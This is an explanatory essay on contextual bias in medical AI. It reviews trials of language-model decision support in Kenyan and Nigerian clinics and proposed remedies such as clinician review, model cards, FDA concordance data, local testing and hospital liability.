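*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), from a Harvard group led by Marinka Zitnik, describes a broader problem than Price does. It defines contextual errors as outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. One cause, which Price also describes, is moving a model to a new hospital, region or population. Another is training on general medical literature, exam-style questions or narrow tasks that leave out much of real care. Contextual errors can therefore happen even at the hospital that supplied the data, for example when a model trained on adult heart patients is used to give advice about a child.

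Their proposed solution is "context-switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, patients, available data and local practices while in use, without retraining. For instance, a model that reads X-rays at a major hospital would adapt to a clinic that has much less information about each patient. This would require training data that record the context of care, models that can detect a change of context, and tests across many settings. Their article in *Nature Medicine* includes no experiment.

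### Language models in Kenyan clinics

By 2025, researchers were testing language models with real patients in low-resource settings. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. It reads what a clinician enters and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with comments. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult.

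*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 patient visits at clinics run by Penda Health. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Penda had to actively encourage its staff to use it.

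In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then reported a randomized trial of the tool's effect on patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

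Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

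Other results were better. Without an AI's help, Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher when the clinician had the tool. They attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents. Prescribing for malaria and treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably change.

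The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is evidence that a model built in a rich country will not usually give bad advice in a poorer one. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases, and the reviewers judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. The tool's limited effect on patients may therefore be partly due to how clinicians used good advice.

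Penda is an atypical low-resource provider because it is urban, keeps electronic records and regularly audits its care. The researchers suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards, but such clinics may also find it harder to use. The trial tested the model, instructions and staff together, so it can't separate the effects of different patients from those of different resources. It is also unknown whether the benefits would carry over to richer countries, according to the University of Birmingham's announcement of the trial.

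### Two sets of doctors in Nigeria

A study in Kano, Nigeria, came closer to testing whether advice suits local care. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with community health workers at two private clinics. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. An on-site physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study included 660 patients, and the ratings covered about 450 of them.

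The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The advice may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but the evidence for this was weak.

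Academic physicians in Kano reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the on-site ratings showed serious problems or large changes. By the academic physicians' ratings, the model's advice cut the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients showed a drop of about four points, which could be due to chance.

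The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended additional care. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks, or that the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The second explanation would be close to what Price predicted, because the advice impressed the academic physicians more than the on-site physicians who would have to carry it out. The study cannot show which group was right.

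Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on the opinions of the health workers or the physicians. The health workers had ordered far too many malaria tests. The model's advice reduced these unnecessary tests but increased unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases detected. The on-site physicians ordered fewer tests than the health workers but also missed most cases of anemia, so agreement with the physicians is an imperfect measure of good care.

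In both Kenya and Nigeria, expert reviews of the notes showed more improvement than the measures closest to patients. Better notes may be easier to produce than better health, and two weeks is a short time to see a benefit. Still, a developer who relied only on expert review would have judged these tools too favorably.

### Can a clinic tell the model what it lacks?

Unlike the systems Price had in mind, a language model has usually been trained on text about medicine in many settings, and a clinician can tell it that there is no intensive care nearby. It is not yet clear how well models use such information.

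Language models may default to the prescribing habits of richer countries. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' recommendations with physicians' prescriptions for children with epilepsy in Uganda. The models agreed with the physicians to some extent, but neurologists who read the models' reasoning traced the errors to "Western prescribing defaults" that ignored local practice. This is the clearest example here of the kind of treatment error Price expected, although the errors come from a general model's training rather than one hospital's records. Because the study compared the models with existing prescriptions, it does not show that following the models would have harmed the children. The researchers propose adapting models with a limited amount of data from each site and sending the most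 uncertain cases to a specialist.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most language models matched physicians' accuracy on a set of basic cases, but more often recommended a visit, test or referral when something less intensive would have been sensible. Superficial changes to how a case was presented often made this worse.

Instructions can counteract these tendencies, at least partly. Penda's prompt told the model to follow Kenyan national guidelines and described the local health system, and Kenyan physicians approved of most of the alerts they reviewed. In Nigeria, the researchers wrote their prompt to avoid excessive laboratory testing, but the model's advice still led to more tests that physicians considered useless. Neither trial compared its prompt with one that left out the local information, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped.

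*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing how models respond to stated limits. When the researchers limited the length of the visit, models and physicians both sensibly concentrated on the most valuable services, but they also became less consistent. A short visit is a simpler constraint than missing equipment or staff. A direct test would give a model the same patients with and without the statement that the clinic has no intensive care, then ask doctors who work in such clinics to judge the advice.

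Li and colleagues doubt that prompting can solve the problem by itself, because how well it works depends on the user's knowledge and time, and staff in rural clinics have little chance to refine their questions. A health system can partly avoid this reliance on individual users by writing the instructions once for all its clinics, as Penda did.

Some limits are also hard to report. A nurse can easily say that there is no intensive care unit, but in the invented example of the strong and mild drugs, the right choice depended on the clinic's own death rate from complications. A small clinic may never have recorded that rate, and a model can't get it from a description of the building and staff.

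## Remedies: clinicians, labels, data, regulation and local checks

In 2019, Price discussed four main remedies for contextual bias. He had little faith in clinician review and labels, which medicine already uses. He had more hope for public investment in data and for FDA rules requiring developers to show that a product works outside its original setting. He has since added local testing and liability to these remedies, and has become more willing to let AI work without a clinician checking each answer.

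### Clinicians as a check

Medicine usually leaves the final decision to a clinician, the "human in the loop", who can reject advice that doesn't suit the patient or the clinic. Price gives four reasons to doubt that clinicians will catch contextual errors, starting with the weakest.

Clinicians often don't know the best treatment themselves. Much of ordinary medicine lacks good evidence, and some surgeons already attempt the gallbladder cancer operation in hospitals where they should stop. A clinician with a mistaken belief may even overrule good advice.

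Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when they know, or should know, that it is wrong. They may accept bad advice, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Researchers have observed this in prescribing and in reading mammograms and heart tracings. Price does not want to eliminate deference, because good software improves care on average and constant second-guessing would waste that benefit. Clinicians can also defer too little, as the Kenyan trial showed.

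Doctors' skills may also fade. Price cites Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, who argue that malpractice law will push doctors to rely on AI once it performs well, until doctors no longer know enough to judge it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that some evidence of fading skills has since appeared among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

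Price's strongest reason for doubting that clinicians will catch bad advice is that there is often no expert present. A skilled surgeon could reject bad advice about gallbladder cancer, but democratizing expertise is meant to help places that have no such surgeon. As he later told Michigan Law, a tool that replaces an ophthalmologist loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check its answers.

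Price (2025) builds on this point in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, which The Regulatory Review summarizes in *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Clinicians often fail to notice flawed models, even with tools meant to explain the output, and those in poorly funded settings have the least time to check. Price proposes that while clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals give them a specific, limited job and train them for it. Explaining a result kindly to a patient, for example, is a different job from checking its accuracy. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool, with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its work after it reaches the market.

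Random audits could easily miss contextual bias, however. Suppose auditors check ten cases at each of 100 clinics, and at one clinic the AI gives bad advice to one patient in ten. The auditors have a 35% chance of seeing no bad advice from that clinic. If they do see one case, it is one among 1,000 and may look like an ordinary mistake. They would need larger samples from the clinics least like the hospital where the AI was trained.

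Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors went further than Price in an August 2026 essay in the Journal of the American Medical Association, arguing that clinician review may soon make care worse. Medical Economics reports that they cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people alone had done better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI alone had done better. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence on AI's medical performance comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

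The finding about teams also depends on whether the clinician or the AI is better at the task. An AI that outperforms doctors in a test may do worse than a local clinician at a hospital with different patients or equipment, and the clinician's review could still help there.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, defends clinician review. According to its announcement, it adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool under physician oversight. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte replied to Emanuel's essay that performing a diagnostic test is not practicing medicine, and that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Physicians have an obvious stake in this argument, but review does catch some errors. At the AMA's meeting, a delegate described a program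 that mistook a patient's hemoglobin level for HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes.

Another delegate, Leanna Knight, raised an objection closer to Price's subject. She warned that AI could spread mainly in underserved communities, where patients would get "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), which reposts a news report. This is a serious risk where a physician is available and someone wants to save money by using AI instead, but where there is no physician, insisting on one leaves patients without care from either a physician or AI.

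### Labels and disclosure

A label could warn users that a product learned from one kind of hospital. Price sees three problems with this.

Ideally, a clinic could use such a label to predict how well the product will perform there and what errors to expect. The label would be hard to write because nobody yet knows which differences between hospitals matter most.

Clinicians may also ignore the label. Doctors routinely use drugs and devices "off-label", for purposes the FDA has not approved. Price cites a study of heart procedures in US children that found off-label use in half of all procedures and in 99% of stent implantations. Doctors would be just as tempted to use an algorithm from a famous hospital outside its limits. A developer could program an algorithm trained on adults to refuse to give advice about children, but Price thinks this would be difficult.

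Price's main objection is that a label would defeat its purpose if clinicians followed it. If the label limits the product to well-funded hospitals, poorer clinics avoid the product's errors but also lose the expertise it offers. A restrictive label might still encourage developers to test more widely so they can sell to more clinics, if those clinics can pay enough to make it worthwhile.

Since Price's article, the federal government has introduced something similar for hospitals that buy AI. In January 2024, ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies electronic health record software, issued a rule on the software's decision-support tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must give users detailed information about any predictive AI they supply as part of a certified system. Officials call this information a "model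 card". Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

The same office, ASTP/ONC, now proposes to drop the model card requirement entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule that was still pending in August 2026. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

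The first reason resembles Price's point that clinicians ignore labels. But a hospital deciding whether to buy or test a model can use a model card even if no doctor reads it. The cards also cover products that the FDA may never examine. In his 2022 essay, Price found no sign that any AI built by a records vendor, such as Epic's sepsis model, had gone through FDA review before sale.

### Data from ordinary clinics

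If developers use leading hospitals because the data are there, governments can pay to create data elsewhere. Price recommends investing in the computers, staff and common standards that let a community clinic collect good records, and in large shared datasets that any developer can use. He expects private companies to underinvest in both, because much of the benefit goes to others and a company gains an advantage by keeping its data secret. But a developer could pay for a clinic's data system in return for access to the records. Price would also add a research exemption to the HIPAA privacy rule. An early draft of the 21st Century Cures Act included one, but Congress removed it.

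Price's main example of a shared dataset is All of Us, a program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When he wrote, it planned to collect genetic sequences, treatments and outcomes from more than a million Americans. Half were to come from groups traditionally underrepresented in medical research, or 75% if poor and rural people were also counted. He still cited the program in 2022, adding that local hospitals could use such datasets to see where a product is likely to go wrong and as a standard for comparison.

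All of Us does more to address differences between patients than between hospitals. Price expects many participants to get their care in low-resource settings, but the program recruits individuals rather than clinics. An algorithm can learn when a strong drug becomes too dangerous only if its data include which clinic treated each patient and what that clinic could do. If a rural patient travels to a leading hospital for chemotherapy, their record makes the data more diverse but doesn't show what would have happened closer to home.

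Price acknowledges the objection that clinics short of money should spend it on care rather than data. He argues that better data would eventually benefit their patients, but he does not claim that data are the best use of scarce funds.

### Evidence that a product works elsewhere

Price's other main proposal in 2019 was that the FDA require concordance data, his term for evidence that a product also performs well outside the context in which it was developed. A company whose AI recommends treatments would have to test those recommendations in the poorer settings where clinicians are likely to use it. Price points to the IDx-DR trial, conducted in ten primary care clinics. He also cites a 1993 law that requires NIH-funded clinical research to include women and minorities, although it covers research grants, not product approval.

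The requirement would be expensive at first, because poorer clinics often lack the records needed to test on existing data, and a company might have to run additional clinical trials. Price expects concordance rules and data investment to reinforce each other. Better records would make the tests cheaper, and the rules would give companies a reason to help pay for better records. Insurers could also rely on the test results instead of the training hospital's reputation, which would weaken one of the several other pressures to rely on leading hospitals.

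The FDA has moved partway toward this. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, it recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It gives large academic hospitals and community hospitals as an example of diverse settings, and wants companies to analyze results by site and, where relevant, by the user's skill.

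This falls short of Price's proposal. FDA guidance is not binding. Three academic hospitals in different states would be geographically diverse even if none of them were poor. The FDA gives the example of using both academic and community hospitals to make the sample of patients more representative, but a representative sample doesn't establish whether a community hospital can safely carry out the recommended treatment. The FDA also says AI products may need a higher proportion of US data in their clinical tests than other devices do. This is sensible for American patients, but it makes foreign data less useful as an alternative to data from leading US hospitals.

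The FDA has made slow progress toward a final version, which it put on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, including language models. It suggests competency tests loosely based on how physicians train and prove their ability. Oversight would be stricter for products that act more independently and whose errors could do more harm, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Products that patients use directly might face tighter controls, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

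A test of the AI's competence is close to what Price proposed in 2025. But it would not replace concordance data, since a doctor who passes an exam still has to adapt to the hospital that hires them. Lenz (2026) also points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is only a set of ideas and 26 questions, not even draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

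### Testing where the AI is used

In his 2022 essay, Price argues that the FDA can't do this job alone. Hospitals and insurers build AI for their own use, which the agency rarely reviews, and the 21st Century Cures Act exempts much decision-support software. Some developers had discussed with FDA officials how to avoid review by keeping a human sufficiently involved. A clinician's involvement can therefore exempt a product from central review, though Price doubts the clinician will catch its errors.

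Price's answer is distributed governance, in which hospitals and clinics do part of the testing and oversight themselves, with outside support. Duke University's health system shows how thorough this can be:

1. Clinical leaders decide what the model should achieve and how much it should improve on current practice.
2. Staff test it on past records, then on current ones.
3. The model runs in the background of the records system. A small group of testers sees its output, sometimes with a delay, but does not use it to change anyone's care.
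4. Duke evaluates the model in a prospective study, which follows new patients.
5. Only then can the model enter routine care, where staff should continue to monitor it.

The University of Michigan runs models in the background for at least six months before a committee decides whether to use them. This silent testing can reveal that a model predicts badly for local patients. The prospective study matters because silent testing can't show what happens when clinicians follow a model's advice.

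Both examples are wealthy academic centers, and Price learned about their procedures by interviewing people who work on them. He writes that leaving each site to create its own system is "a recipe for failure", because the clinics that could gain most from AI have the fewest people to test it. Michigan's committee members do this work on top of their other duties, but nurses at a short-staffed clinic don't have time to do the same.

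Small clinics also have few patients to test on. If a clinic sees 20 patients with a disease during a six-month trial and the model detects 16 of them, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Pooling results with similar clinics would narrow that range, though adding staff would not.

Price suggests that other organizations take on some of the work. The FDA could establish that a product works in principle, and organizations such as OCHIN, which vets AI products and connects them to its members' record systems, could handle more of the rest. Governments could pay for monitoring tools and guides to which tests are essential. He admits it is hard to know which steps a poor clinic can safely skip. Only well-funded hospitals can realistically be expected to complete every step, but skipping some tests may make a product too risky to use.

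Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). Such a framework would address some products that the FDA rarely sees but would do little for clinics that cannot build or test their own AI.

### Who pays for mistakes

Liability affects who has a reason to do this testing. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that relying on clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist thinks a thyroid lump is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the result could lead to unnecessary treatment, but the doctor could be blamed for rejecting it if the tool was right.

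In *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024), Price and the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries involving AI. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information that a hospital needs to monitor the product.

The proposal puts pressure on the institution that chooses the product and can test it, instead of on a doctor with a few minutes to decide. The exception for developers would matter more if the government drops the model cards, since hospitals would then have to obtain much of that information by contract. The proposal fits poor hospitals less well. A clinic that can't afford to monitor AI might avoid using it for fear of lawsuits, even when the product would be better than the clinic's current care. Shared testing services would make the hospital's duty more realistic.

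### Cost and three traps

Price wants developers to include the cost of treatment when they score outcomes, so that algorithms don't spread needlessly expensive care. He doubts this will happen soon, because rationing is highly controversial in the United States and many providers earn more by providing more care. So he thinks the first systems to consider cost will more likely try to increase revenue.

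Price also warns that efforts to fix contextual bias can go wrong in three ways. Too much tailoring would give each place an AI trained only on its own care, so an algorithm from rural Indian clinics would suit similar clinics but give them none of the expertise of better-equipped specialists. Too little tailoring would produce advice that works everywhere because it never recommends a PET scan or a risky operation, even at hospitals that do these well. The third is what economists call the Nirvana fallacy, rejecting an imperfect option because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Price thinks AI for patients without access to a specialist should be compared with the care they get now, and that even flawed AI might be a large improvement.
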